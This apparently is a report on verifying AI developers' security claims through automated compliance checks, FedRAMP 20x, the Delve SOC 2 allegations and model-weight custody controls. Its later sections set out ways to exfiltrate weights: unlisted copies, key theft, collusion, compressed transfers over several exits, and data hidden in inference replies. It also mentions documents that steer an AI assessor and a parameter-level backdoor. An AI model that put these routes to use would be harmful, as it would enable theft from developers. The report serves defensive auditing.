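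When a check fails, Takamura and Licata's first step is to determine whether the fault is in the system or the specification. They describe an administrator who connects machines to the network without authorising or patching them, and another who authorises and patches the machines but forgets to add them to the inventory. The same check fails in both cases, although only the first network contains unpatched machines.

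Staff can respond to an unauthorised device by removing it, authorising it or accepting the risk. Only removal takes the device off the network, but authorising it also makes the check pass. An outsider reviewing passed checks would therefore want to know how many earlier failures the developer resolved by changing the rule or the list of authorised devices.

### What software can decide

Software can determine whether a statement is true when the facts are available as data, someone has written the rule in a form that can be compared with that data, and there is a way to compute the difference. Settings and permissions usually meet these conditions. Physical protection and staff behaviour often don't, although parts of them leave records that a program can read.

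| Statement | What software can establish | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks every listed action until a second person approves | The setting at each listed location, and the result of an attempted read | Whether the list includes every way of copying the weights |
| The requester and approver are different people | Whether the two accounts belong to different employees in the staff records | Whether one employee has lent the other a password |
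| No emergency route skips the approval | Which accounts are exempt in the access system | Whether there are routes outside that system, such as a spare key to the backup store |
| No administrator can remove the rule alone | Which accounts have permission to change it | Whether the administrators share their credentials |
| Only authorised people enter the server room | Whose badges opened the door | Whether anyone followed a colleague in |
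| Approvers read each request before agreeing | How long each approval took | Whether the approver understood the request |

A single control can contain both kinds of statement. NIST's control on mobile devices contains four statements. Three are that the organisation has established certain requirements and guidance, and somebody has to read the documents to judge that. The fourth is that the organisation authorises the devices that connect to its systems, which a program can check by comparing the connected devices with an approved list.

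A high rate of automation may therefore be a poor measure of how much of the risk a developer has covered. FedRAMP 20x, a US government programme for approving cloud services, aims to validate at least 80% of its requirements automatically, but *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that the programme's first indicators drew on no controls from the families for physical protection, maintenance or storage media. An AI developer could pass every check of its access settings and still be exposed to bribery or an armed break-in.

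### What a pass rests on

A check can report a pass when the control has failed. This is called a false negative, because the check missed a defect. The cause may be the collector, the credentials it uses, the list of systems in scope or the rule.

IR 8011 assumes that collectors are set up to provide reliable, accurate, complete and timely data. This is reasonable for an organisation that monitors itself, but it assumes much of what an outsider verifying a developer's claim needs to establish, because the developer runs the collector. An employee who controls the collector could make it report two approvals everywhere. Hardware attestation could show which code the collector's machine was running, but the settings the collector received from the storage system might still be false.

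A collector can only read what its credentials allow. If its account has no access to a research team's storage, the system may leave those locations out of the results instead of returning an error. Giving the collector more access is also risky, because an account that can inspect every storage location is attractive to a thief. Ideally, the account could read the access settings for every location but not read any weights.

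An incomplete list of systems can make the results badly misleading. Suppose the developer's security plan lists 1,000 storage locations that hold weights, and an hourly check of all 1,000 reports a 100% pass rate. Researchers have also put copies in 12 other locations for an experiment and never registered them. The check misses these locations, and one engineer acting alone can read any of these copies.

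Takamura and Licata recommend measuring completeness, for example as the percentage of devices for which the system collects complete data. If the developer calculates this from its own list, the result is also 100%, because the 12 missing locations are absent from both the numerator and the denominator. Even a correct count would only reduce the pass rate to 98.8%, which looks like a minor problem even though the claim is false.

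A program that works from the developer's list cannot find the unregistered locations, however often it runs, and neither can an assessor who samples from that list. An assessor who could draw 50 locations at random from all 1,012 would have about a 46% chance of including at least one of the unregistered ones.

The remedy is to search for storage locations independently and compare the result with the list. IR 8011 has a similar test for hardware, which reports every device that the monitoring system finds but that is not on the authorised list. For the weights, the developer could build the independent list from the cloud providers' bills or from records of large transfers. If the search found all 1,012 locations, subtracting the 1,000 registered ones would leave the 12 that need attention. However, Takamura and Licata warn that the search may miss equipment isolated from the main network,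 and it would certainly miss a copy on an unplugged disk.

The rule can also be wrong. It might require two approvals for reading a file but not for backing up the whole disk. Someone might also have edited a correct rule and made it wrong. In IR 8011, the rules can include approved deviations such as waivers, so a waiver for an emergency account could turn a failure into a pass while the account keeps its access. Takamura and Licata recommend that only authorised people can change the rules.

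An outside assessor could also record a hash of the rules and of the list of locations with every set of results. OSCAL already requires a new identifier whenever a file changes, but the software that saves the file generates that identifier, so someone could secretly edit the file and keep the old identifier. A changed hash would reveal the edit, and the assessor could then ask for the reason.

### Proving the rules correct

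The rules in a large assessment interact, so a mistake may appear only for an unusual combination of inputs. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses formal verification to look for such mistakes. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties for every permitted input.

In their framework, a human assessor inspects specified files in a software project and scores each control from 0 to 3, with 3 the strongest. A program then calculates how feasible various attacks are. It takes the attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of techniques used against AI systems, which also lists mitigations for them. Each mitigation depends on mandatory controls, all of which are needed, and compensating controls, which can substitute for one another. Its strength is

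strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score).

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the compensating controls score 0 and 2, the mitigation's strength is min(1, 2) = 1. Further rules convert the strengths into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique. A technique gets level 3, the most feasible, if any of its core mitigations has a strength of 0. It gets level 0 only if all its core mitigations have a strength of 3 and all its optional ones have at least 2.

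Huang and colleagues verified four properties of these rules:

- All results stay between 0 and 3.
- Every possible set of scores produces a result for every technique.
- When several rules apply, the program follows the stated order of priority.
- Raising the score of a control never makes an attack more feasible.

They split these into 302 smaller statements and used a solver, a program that searches for values meeting given conditions, to look for a counterexample to each. The solver found none. The fourth property is probably the most useful in practice, because without it a developer could get a worse result for improving its security.

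The proofs cover the calculation but not the scores that go into it. To test how much the scores depended on the assessor, Huang and colleagues had two people independently score 15 controls in each of two open-source projects. The assessors gave the same score in 60% of the 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. In the remaining case, vulnerability scanning in the KServe project, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a 2. They disagreed mostly where the documentation described a practice but no file showed the project enforcing it.

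In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, a 0 for a mandatory control reduces the whole mitigation to 0, and if that mitigation is a core one, every attack technique that relies on it gets the highest feasibility level. This gives some reason to doubt their argument that differences of one level are unlikely to change the overall results much.

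The evidence can also be wrong. For access control, the assessor looks at a project's introductory page, security policy and other documentation. A false sentence in any of these could earn a good score, and all 302 proofs would still hold. The framework is strict about missing evidence, scoring the control 0. It also responds to real improvements. When Huang and colleagues added automated security scanning and an inventory of software components to copies of two projects, one attack technique in each fell from level 1 to level 0.

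The proofs also don't establish which rules are appropriate. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version in which the weakest linked control determines each mitigation's strength. All five projects they studied then got the worst possible total, and improving eight of the controls made no difference. Under a more permissive version, based on the strongest linked control, the improvements were larger than under the original rules. People have to choose between these versions, and their choice can affect a developer's result more than any work on its servers.

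The same technique could verify the check on the weights. A solver could prove that the program never records "satisfied" for a location whose recorded settings allow someone to read the weights after one approval. The proof would remain valid even if the collector had been tampered with or 12 locations were missing from the list.

### Language models as assessors' tools

IR 8011 concentrates on tests because examining documents and interviewing people are harder to automate. Takamura and Licata explain that software would need to capture the material and interpret it accurately. Language models are the obvious candidates. A model could read a developer's access policy, find the passages relevant to each determination statement and flag where the policy differs from the actual settings.

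Some security teams already use AI in this work. Teuscher, who led several submissions to the FedRAMP 20x pilot, reports needing only one or two full-time engineers, thanks to AI tools and the results of earlier audits. This indicates how much effort was involved but doesn't show how often the tools were wrong.

A model could also do the scoring in a framework like that of Huang and colleagues. Their two human assessors gave exactly the same score in about 60% of cases, which is a rough standard for the model. Agreement is a weak test of accuracy, however, because the model and the assessor might both rely on the same false sentence in the documentation. A better test would use systems with known faults. For example, someone could switch off the second approval on a test server, leave the policy unchanged, and see whether the model still reports that the control works.

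Using a model as an assessor creates problems that a fixed rule avoids. A model may give different answers to the same question on different runs, which makes an assessment harder to repeat. The developer under assessment also supplies the documents, and could include text designed to steer the model towards a favourable finding. If the developer also supplies the model, the assessor depends on the developer's own product to evaluate its claims.

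An assessor can limit these risks by using the model only to find evidence. The model would return the relevant passage and its location, a person would confirm that the passage supports the stated fact, and a fixed rule would produce the finding. This takes longer than letting the model decide, but another assessor can repeat every step after the search. The model could still miss evidence, so the assessor would still need to read a sample of the documents in full.

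## What trials of automated checking have shown

The largest public trial of automated security checks is FedRAMP 20x, a new route through the US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Companies go through FedRAMP to sell cloud services to federal agencies. This includes AI developers, because agencies use their chatbots as cloud services. On the older route, a company writes a security plan explaining how it meets each SP 800-53 control that applies to its service. Teuscher reports that these plans often run to 800 or 1,000 pages. An accredited outside firm audits the controls, and a federal agency has to sponsor the application. The government announced 20x in March 2025, ran two pilots and opened it to all cloud companies in June 2026.

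### Indicators in place of controls

On the new route, a company shows that it meets a list of Key Security Indicators. Each is a security outcome, usually stated in one sentence. The company is supposed to demonstrate it with automated evidence where possible. FedRAMP (2025) listed 51 indicators for the first pilot. Some resemble the claims AI developers make about their weights. One calls for central, tamper-resistant logging, and another for giving each account as little access as possible and only when needed. But none of the 51 mentions model weights or requires a second person to approve anything, so a company could meet them all and still let one engineer copy a model.

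The indicators are less specific than NIST's controls. One reads, in full, "Regularly review and audit logs." FedRAMP defined "regularly" as at set intervals under a documented plan, but let the company choose the intervals. FedRAMP also lists related SP 800-53 controls for each indicator, so an assessor could look up NIST's procedures for those controls. However, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists six controls and enhancements for a single sentence about automated testing of changes, and does not specify which of their determination statements must be true. Vanta, a compliance software company that took part in the pilot, found that security teams had to decide for themselves what each indicator meant and what counted as evidence.

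The programme aimed to automate at least 80% of its requirements, but companies did not have to reach that figure to pass. For the first pilot, FedRAMP (2025) asked companies to attempt automated validation of every indicator, have an outside assessor validate the approach, and then show FedRAMP how they had done it. Teuscher understood that some indicators would still be checked manually for the time being.

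### The two pilots

In both pilots, the company wrote and ran the checks, an outside assessor reviewed them, and FedRAMP's staff decided whether to authorise the service. The figures below come from FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, its recap of the second phase and its *Timeline*. "Low" and "Moderate" describe how much harm a breach of the service could do.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 |
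| Level | Low | Moderate |
| Who could enter | Anyone | Companies that had passed Phase 1, priority AI services, and tools such as compliance software |
| Submissions | 26 | 14 |
| Initial authorisations | 12 | 8 |

FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 submissions during Phase 1. It had not expected so many, and a government shutdown then delayed the remaining reviews. The submissions ranged in quality from very high to "terribly confusing". MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said too many "were not good enough". He limited entry to the second pilot partly for that reason.

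The Phase 1 recap concludes that the indicators could replace yearly manual assessments with evidence in near real time, "while improving confidence and overall security". The pilot is good evidence that they could replace the assessments, since companies built working checks and FedRAMP's staff understood enough of them to authorise 12 services. The recap gives no figures to support the claim about confidence and security, such as how many faults the checks found that a yearly audit would have missed. It also describes no trial in which someone deliberately broke a control to test whether the check would detect it.

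The participants had an easier task than most AI developers would. Phase 1 was for services that ran on a cloud platform FedRAMP had already authorised and that mainly used that platform's built-in features. Makers of governance and compliance tools, who know this work well and can sell what they learn, were the largest group of submitters. A developer that keeps weights on research clusters and with several cloud providers would have many more places to check.

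Teuscher's 2025 field report describes the work from inside a participating company. The company's software gathered most of the evidence from other systems and displayed it on live dashboards, and a machine-readable file replaced the long security plan. Some of the savings came from redesigning the product. For example, the team moved a vulnerability scanner that normally needs its own server into a container, a self-contained software package. The team then had no operating system of its own to secure, so there was less to check.

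Teuscher also argues that a company shouldn't fail because it has only partly met an indicator, since the aim is an accurate picture of the risk, not a perfect score. This gives companies less reason to hide faults, but a buyer has to read the individual results, because two authorised services may have different weaknesses. Teuscher had previously worked for a compliance software vendor, and the report has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what the process involved than of how well it worked.

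In Phase 2, FedRAMP gave participants more help. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), the first three companies each had five to six hours with the programme's leaders before submitting anything. FedRAMP granted the first authorisations on 6 March 2026. The table lists only the initial eight, and more followed over the spring and summer.

According to FedRAMP's recap of Phase 2, submissions were quicker to review when they had a good interface and files in a consistent format. Reviewers also worked faster when the company had clearly defined what would make each check fail, when the assessor's comments appeared next to the company's results, and when the assessor had reviewed the code of the checks.

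Reviewing the code can catch a badly written rule that a reviewer who reads only the results would miss, but it can't find a storage location missing from the developer's list. FedRAMP describes code review as a practice it observed, so it may not have happened in every submission.

Assessors liked working closely with the companies but didn't know what depth and coverage of testing FedRAMP expected. FedRAMP concluded that assessors needed more guidance to make their approach clear and consistent.

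The recap also praises the "bespoke approach" for freeing security teams from box-ticking, but this approach makes results harder to compare. Separating a control from its test was supposed to let different assessors check the same claim in the same way. In 20x, companies share only a one-sentence outcome, and each designs its own test. FedRAMP has shown that automated evidence can work under this arrangement, but not that two companies that pass the same indicator are equally secure.

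### Where the programme stands

FedRAMP published its consolidated rules in June 2026. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that they become mandatory on 1 January 2027. Classes B, C and D now roughly correspond to Low, Moderate and High, and Class A is a new entry level. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counted 63 indicators, but FedRAMP has since removed ten on matters such as sharing data with the programme, because Phase 2 participants found them confusing. Those obligations still apply as ordinary rules.

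*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity had received the first full Class C certification. By then, seven services had Class A certifications and 14 had Class C certifications from the pilot. Nearly 100 products had started the process, including one from Anthropic. No service had a full Class B or Class D certification. In October, FedRAMP published draft requirements for a Class D pilot, which will be the first test of 20x at the highest level.

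The new rules also change what assessors write. FedRAMP has dropped the separate assessment plan and report for the certifications it handles itself, and assessors no longer recommend for or against certification. They give their findings to the company, which keeps them in a file called the Security Decision Record. FedRAMP expects each summary to describe what the assessor examined and how, what evidence supported the result, and where the company's implementation failed or remained in dispute. Readers could then see how thorough each test was, which was unclear in the pilots. Because the company keeps the file, assessors would be wise to keep a signed copy of their findings.

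FedTech reported in May 2026 that most federal agencies had not yet reviewed a FedRAMP 20x package and that many weren't sure what to do with one.

### What OpenAI's authorisation covers

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x authorisation at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot for organisations, and the API Platform, which lets customers' software send requests to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise had been the first service on a list of AI products that FedRAMP (2025) would prioritise. To qualify, a developer had to offer features such as single sign-on and keep customers' data separate. One criterion concerned models and required that information from training on a customer's data not leave that customer's environment without permission. This protects the customer's secrets rather than the developer's model weights.

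The authorisation applies to separate government versions of the products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, software must send requests to a dedicated government address, where six API methods are available. ChatGPT on the web supports only ordinary chat, and its search uses stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. OpenAI runs these versions with additional access restrictions and does not train models on their customers' data. The page does not mention the systems that train the models, the company's internal evaluations or where OpenAI stores the weights.

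FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) determines whether any of these fall inside the boundary. It requires a company to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This wording dates from June 2026, two months after OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI also referred to a Minimum Assessment Scope.

The machines that answer agencies' requests handle federal data, so they should be inside the boundary. There is also a good case for including the storage they load the weights from, because someone who replaced the model with an altered one could corrupt the answers. The indicators on access and logging would then apply to the copy of the weights stored there. But the risk of theft alone doesn't bring a storage location inside the boundary, because a thief who only copies the weights doesn't take or change any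 federal data. Copies of the model on research machines would probably be outside.

It is harder to say whether training systems are in scope. A cautious company might include its training cluster because a flaw planted during training could later affect federal users. Another might leave the cluster out on the grounds that it never handles federal data. Schellman, a firm that carries out such assessments, interprets the 2026 rules as letting the company being assessed decide the scope. Internal evaluations are almost certainly out of scope, since they normally neither hold nor affect federal data.

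OpenAI shares the authorisation's scope and supporting evidence with agencies through its online Trust Portal, so the public cannot confirm what the authorisation covers. For outsiders, the authorisation is good evidence that OpenAI met the indicators for a service it runs for agencies. It is very weak evidence that nobody can copy the company's models, and almost no evidence that OpenAI ran its evaluations as reported.

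OpenAI's commercial audits also cover only particular products, and its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which audit frameworks cover each one. A customer who wants assurance about the model weights therefore has to ask which systems an audit covered, even when the developer has passed several audits.

### The allegations against Delve

One of those frameworks, SOC 2, is a common requirement for US technology companies that sell to other businesses. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines a company's controls over customer data and reports on them. A Type II report covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period. Several vendors sell platforms that help companies gather evidence for these reports. One vendor, Delve, is a start-up founded in 2023 that promised to do most of the work with AI.

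In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve of faking much of this process (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). DeepDelver alleged that the company gave customers ready-made evidence of board meetings and security tests that had never happened, and wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. According to the article, more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months had gone through the same two audit firms, which simply signed the reports. DeepDelver also claimed that most of the automated connections to customers' systems were only forms for uploading screenshots.

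DeepDelver's company received a finished public web page about its security before doing any compliance work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and simulated data recoveries, but the company had done neither.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises an analysis of customers' audit reports found through a leaked spreadsheet. According to the analysis, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had identically worded conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. The allegations also included conclusions written before the observation period ended, and controls marked effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

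Delve denied the claims. It said it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for final opinions. It described the supposedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates and said that customers can choose their own auditors.

The repeated text is weaker evidence than it may seem, because audit reports contain a lot of standard wording. An auditor could paste the same flawed sentence into 259 reports after testing every company properly. Conclusions dated before the end of the observation period would be much harder to explain, because nobody can know in March that a control will keep working until June. DeepDelver is anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve, but published links to the leaked reports so that others could repeat the comparison.

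DeepDelver also admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If that was typical, customers also had reasons to accept false evidence, since the reports helped them win business.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a later commentary, describes the dispute as still unfolding. No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegations, so they remain unproven.

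### Warnings from the accounting profession

Accountants had raised similar concerns before DeepDelver's article appeared. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2. In February 2026 its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a feature on the vendors of these platforms. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said there were signs that speed "may come at the expense of quality and objectivity". Terry O'Brien, another member, described reports so alike that only the client's logo differed.

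A platform that pulls settings directly from a client's systems can replace dozens of screenshots, and accountants quoted in the article valued this. But they worried about vendors that promise a result within weeks or even hours and then refer the client to an accounting firm in their own network. An auditor under that pressure may rely too much on the client's answers. The vendors replied that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

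In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* advised accountants to look closely at their contracts with platform vendors for any terms that shift professional judgment or access to evidence to the vendor. An auditor who sees only the evidence the vendor chooses to display cannot tell what the vendor has left out.

The AICPA then changed its instructions for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. A firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody tailored them to each client. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that checking one engagement is often not enough. The suggested response to warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, includes comparing several engagements, often about five, from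 different partners at the firm.

Five reports are enough if a firm copies nearly everything, because any two will match, but a sample that small is less reliable if the firm copies only occasionally. If a firm with many reports based one in five of them on the same template, a random sample of five would include two or more of the copies only about 26% of the time. Comparing a report with the previous year's, which the guidance also suggests, might catch some of the copying that this misses.

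The guidance does not name Delve or make findings about any particular company. In October 2026, the AICPA also proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria, according to headlines on its *Audit & Assurance* page.

### Who writes the check, who runs it and who sees the evidence

FedRAMP 20x and the process that DeepDelver describes both promise faster audits through software. They differ in who does what.

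| | FedRAMP 20x | Delve, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the check | The cloud company, sometimes with the assessor reviewing the code | Delve, including the auditor's test procedures |
| Who runs it | The cloud company's software, repeatedly | In many cases nobody, because the customer accepts ready-made evidence |
| Who reaches the conclusion | The assessor for each finding, and FedRAMP for the certification | Delve, before the auditor's review |
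| Who can inspect the evidence | The assessor, FedRAMP and federal agencies | The auditor, who signs without testing it |

In 20x the company under assessment writes and runs its own checks too. The important difference between the two cases is that in 20x someone else can read the rule, compare it with the raw evidence and refuse to accept the result. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lets companies take their assessor's advice on improving the checks, unless this is likely to compromise the assessor's objectivity. For example, an assessor could tell an AI developer that its check on the weights ignores backups, but if the assessor then wrote the new check, a second person would need to review it.

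A company's claim goes untested if an auditor signs without looking or an agency never opens a 20x package, even when they have the right to inspect the evidence. IANS advises companies to choose five to ten controls at random and confirm that the evidence for each exists and is current. An AI developer's customers could ask for the same check.

A company can apply for FedRAMP's new Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report from an accounting firm, so a worthless report could help a service get federal approval. FedRAMP requires the complete report and verified documentation of the audit engagement, which should help show that a real firm took the job but would not prove that the firm tested anything.

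The pattern that DeepDelver alleges became visible only when a leak let people compare hundreds of reports. A customer reading one report could not have noticed it. FedRAMP can make such comparisons without a leak, because it receives packages from many companies and now publishes standard formats for them. It could look for evidence files that are identical across unrelated companies, or for conclusions dated before the tests they rely on. An assessor who works for only one AI developer has no other company's evidence to compare.

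## Checking who holds the model weights

FedRAMP's indicators do not mention model weights, and a SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over customer data. An assessor checking who holds an AI developer's weights has to find suitable controls elsewhere.

The strictest requirements are in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which would confine the weights to "weight enclaves". An enclave is an isolated group of machines inside a larger network, and that larger network has no outside connections. Every system that reads the weights must run in an enclave, whether it trains the model, answers requests or studies the model's inner workings. Each enclave must stay within one site, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The machines may run only code that the developer has tested and signed, so engineers cannot write and try out programs there. Hardware at the enclave's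 boundary must limit how fast data can leave.

Hodgson and colleagues wrote their guide for all kinds of AI systems, and its requirements are lighter. RAND's table of weight controls in that guide has 19 short entries, such as encrypting the weights, storing them on secure servers and verifying them with hashes. None requires a second person's approval, limits outbound data or restricts which code can run on the machines that read the weights.

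RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes 262 controls for the middle of RAND's security scale, aimed at organised cybercrime and insiders. A developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's SP 800-53, so assessors could start from NIST's existing test procedures.

A developer might claim, "We know where every copy of the weights is, and nobody can take one without permission." The table splits this into five statements. The last column is for authorised attackers, meaning staff or hired experts who have permission to try to break the rule. They should use a decoy file, because a successful test on the real weights would create another copy of them.

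| Statement | What an assessor examines | What software checks continuously | What authorised attackers try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is in the inventory | The inventory, storage bills, and records of backups and destroyed disks | The hash of every listed file, and any large files missing from the inventory | Hiding a decoy in a research folder to see whether anyone finds it |
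| Nobody can take the decryption key out of its protected hardware | Who can create, back up or export keys | Key permissions, and whether each use of a key matches an approved job | Extracting a test key with full control of the host computer |
| Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval | The list of actions that need approval, and the emergency routes | Approval settings and exempt accounts | Copying a decoy with one engineer's credentials, or talking a colleague into approving a false request |
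| Data cannot leave fast enough to carry the weights out unnoticed | The network plan, the list of exits and the limiting hardware | The amount of data leaving through each exit and in total | Sending a decoy through every exit at once |
| Only signed code runs on the chips that read the weights | Who can sign code, and how they test it first | Which code each chip reports that it is running | Running an unsigned program |

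### Listing the copies

RAND's table includes a central inventory, but only for "production" models. Read literally, that leaves out research copies and checkpoints, the snapshots that software saves during training. Another entry advises developers to back up their weights regularly, which creates more copies to track. An assessor should therefore require an inventory that covers every copy. A shorter list is also easier to check, and RAND (2024) recommended moving all copies to a limited number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It judged that developers could do this within a year, but that few had.

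The inventory needs to list each copy's location, owner, file hashes and the reason for keeping it. Developers usually split large models across many files, so one copy may have hundreds of hashes. Software can recompute them every night. Reading a 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes.

Hashes reliably confirm that a listed copy is unchanged. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for the same purpose, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish which file it is. The article also describes how Pillar Security and Fujitsu researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. A user might never notice the change, but the file's hash would be completely different.

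Hashes are bad at finding unlisted copies because any change to a file changes its hash. If an engineer changes one parameter, compresses the model or splits it into files of a different size, the new hashes won't match any in the inventory, but the copy is just as useful to a thief. A search for unlisted copies has to rely on cruder signs, such as very large files, sudden growth in a team's storage or the typical layout of a weights file. Encryption also hides the layout, leaving little to detect except the copy's size.

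Copies held by other companies are harder still to check. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. But an inventory entry for a partner's data centre may be based only on what the partner told the developer. To check it, the assessor would need the partner's own records and permission to test its machines.

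### Who controls the keys

Encryption makes a missing copy of the weights much less serious, because nobody can use the file without the key. Huang and colleagues score weight encryption from 0 for unencrypted files to 3 for end-to-end encryption with a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. Encrypting the weights only in storage scores 2.

RAND's table covers weights in storage and in transit, but not in use, when the chips need them unencrypted to calculate. These chips, called accelerators, are specialised for AI and sit inside ordinary host computers, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to read the weights from memory. Under the SL5 draft, the accelerator would receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally. It would keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host can't read, and would encrypt data again before the host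 could see it.

An assessor can check who can create, export or back up a key. Backups matter because someone who takes a spare key from an office safe can bypass all the protected hardware. Software can compare each release of a key with the list of approved jobs and flag any release that doesn't match an approved job. In the live test, authorised attackers with full control of a host computer try to extract a test key or make the key service send it to an unapproved machine.

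Encryption keys need their own tests because they are tiny. A typical key is 256 bits long, so a connection of 1 megabit per second can transmit it in well under a millisecond. Someone who has stolen an encrypted backup needs only those 256 bits to read it. Replacing the key doesn't protect the stolen copy, because the old key still decrypts it.

### Approval by two people

The SL5 draft gives developers two technical ways to enforce two-person approval, and they need different tests. An assessor can test one of them, an approval workflow, with the five determination statements for the production cluster.

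The alternative is split knowledge, in which different people hold parts of a key and nobody has enough to use it alone. An administrator can't override this by changing a setting, so the assessor should instead find out whether the complete key has ever existed in one place, such as the computer that generated it, and who could reach that computer at the time.

Two-person rules also apply to buildings. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest internal clearance to be present at all times in the areas that hold the protected systems, and everybody else needs an escort. Software can use badge records to detect when only one authorised person seems to be inside. In a live test, one of the pair could leave to see whether anyone makes the other leave too.

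A requester's seniority can defeat the approval rule even when the software works. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders at every level, including the chief executive. Most employees would find it hard to refuse a chief executive who wants a quick approval. An assessor could test this by asking the chief executive to request a decoy copy of the weights without a valid reason, then checking whether the approver refuses.

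Two people who collude can steal the weights even under a perfect two-person rule. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and an assessor can check past approvals to see whether the same pairs keep appearing.

### How long it would take to send the weights out

Model weights are large, so defenders can make them slow to steal by limiting the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025 and described them as "preliminary" and less standard than its other security controls. It expects eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being caught, even after taking over much of the company's network. While working on the limits, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

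The calculation is simple:

days = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (exits × bits per second per exit × 86,400)

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Sending it at 1 megabit per second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The next table shows how compression and extra exits change this time.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time through one exit | Time through ten exits |
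|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 19 days |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 28 hours |

Storing a model at 4 bits per parameter is common and usually reduces quality somewhat. The 1-bit row shows how much the answer depends on compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression makes theft through limited connections considerably more practical. An assessor should therefore reject a calculation based only on the size of the developer's own file.

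The number of exits matters as much as the limit on each one. Ten connections limited to 1 megabit per second each can carry 10 megabits per second in total, and a developer could truthfully report the smaller figure. Less obvious exits include backups, software that reports faults to its manufacturer, the connections administrators use in emergencies, and disks. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media when a transfer between enclaves is too large for the limit, but a network limiter does not restrict data that someone carries out on a disk.

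The assessor also has to find out what enforces the limit. If it is a setting on the computer that stores the weights, an attacker who takes over that computer can change it. The SL5 draft calls for hardware that caps the rate even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. To test this, authorised attackers can start with administrator access inside the enclave and send a file of random data through all the exits at once. Random data hardly compresses, so compression won't distort the measured rate. They should also record how long the security team takes to notice, because a limit that gives defenders 46 days to respond is of little use if nobody checks for 60 days.

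The draft leaves two of the most important numbers blank. Thiergart and colleagues set no maximum rate, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker, and they let each organisation choose how often to test for leaks. A developer could set a high limit, test it once every five years and still comply with the wording.

### When the model has millions of users

Limiting outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than everything the system legitimately has to send. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. The assumption probably fails for a popular public service.

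Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about 4 bytes in English. A connection of 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, or 2.7 billion per day. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the uncompressed trillion-parameter model. Any limit on total outgoing data that was high enough to serve its customers would also let a thief send out the whole model in half a day.

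The SL5 draft avoids this problem by prohibiting outside connections, so a developer could not offer a protected model to the public over the internet. The draft is meant mainly for a company whose AI systems do research internally. Such a company can reduce the traffic further, for example by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

A public service needs checks on what the messages contain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request. This stops a compromised server from sending data unprompted, but an attacker could still send ordinary-looking requests and receive stolen data hidden in the answers.

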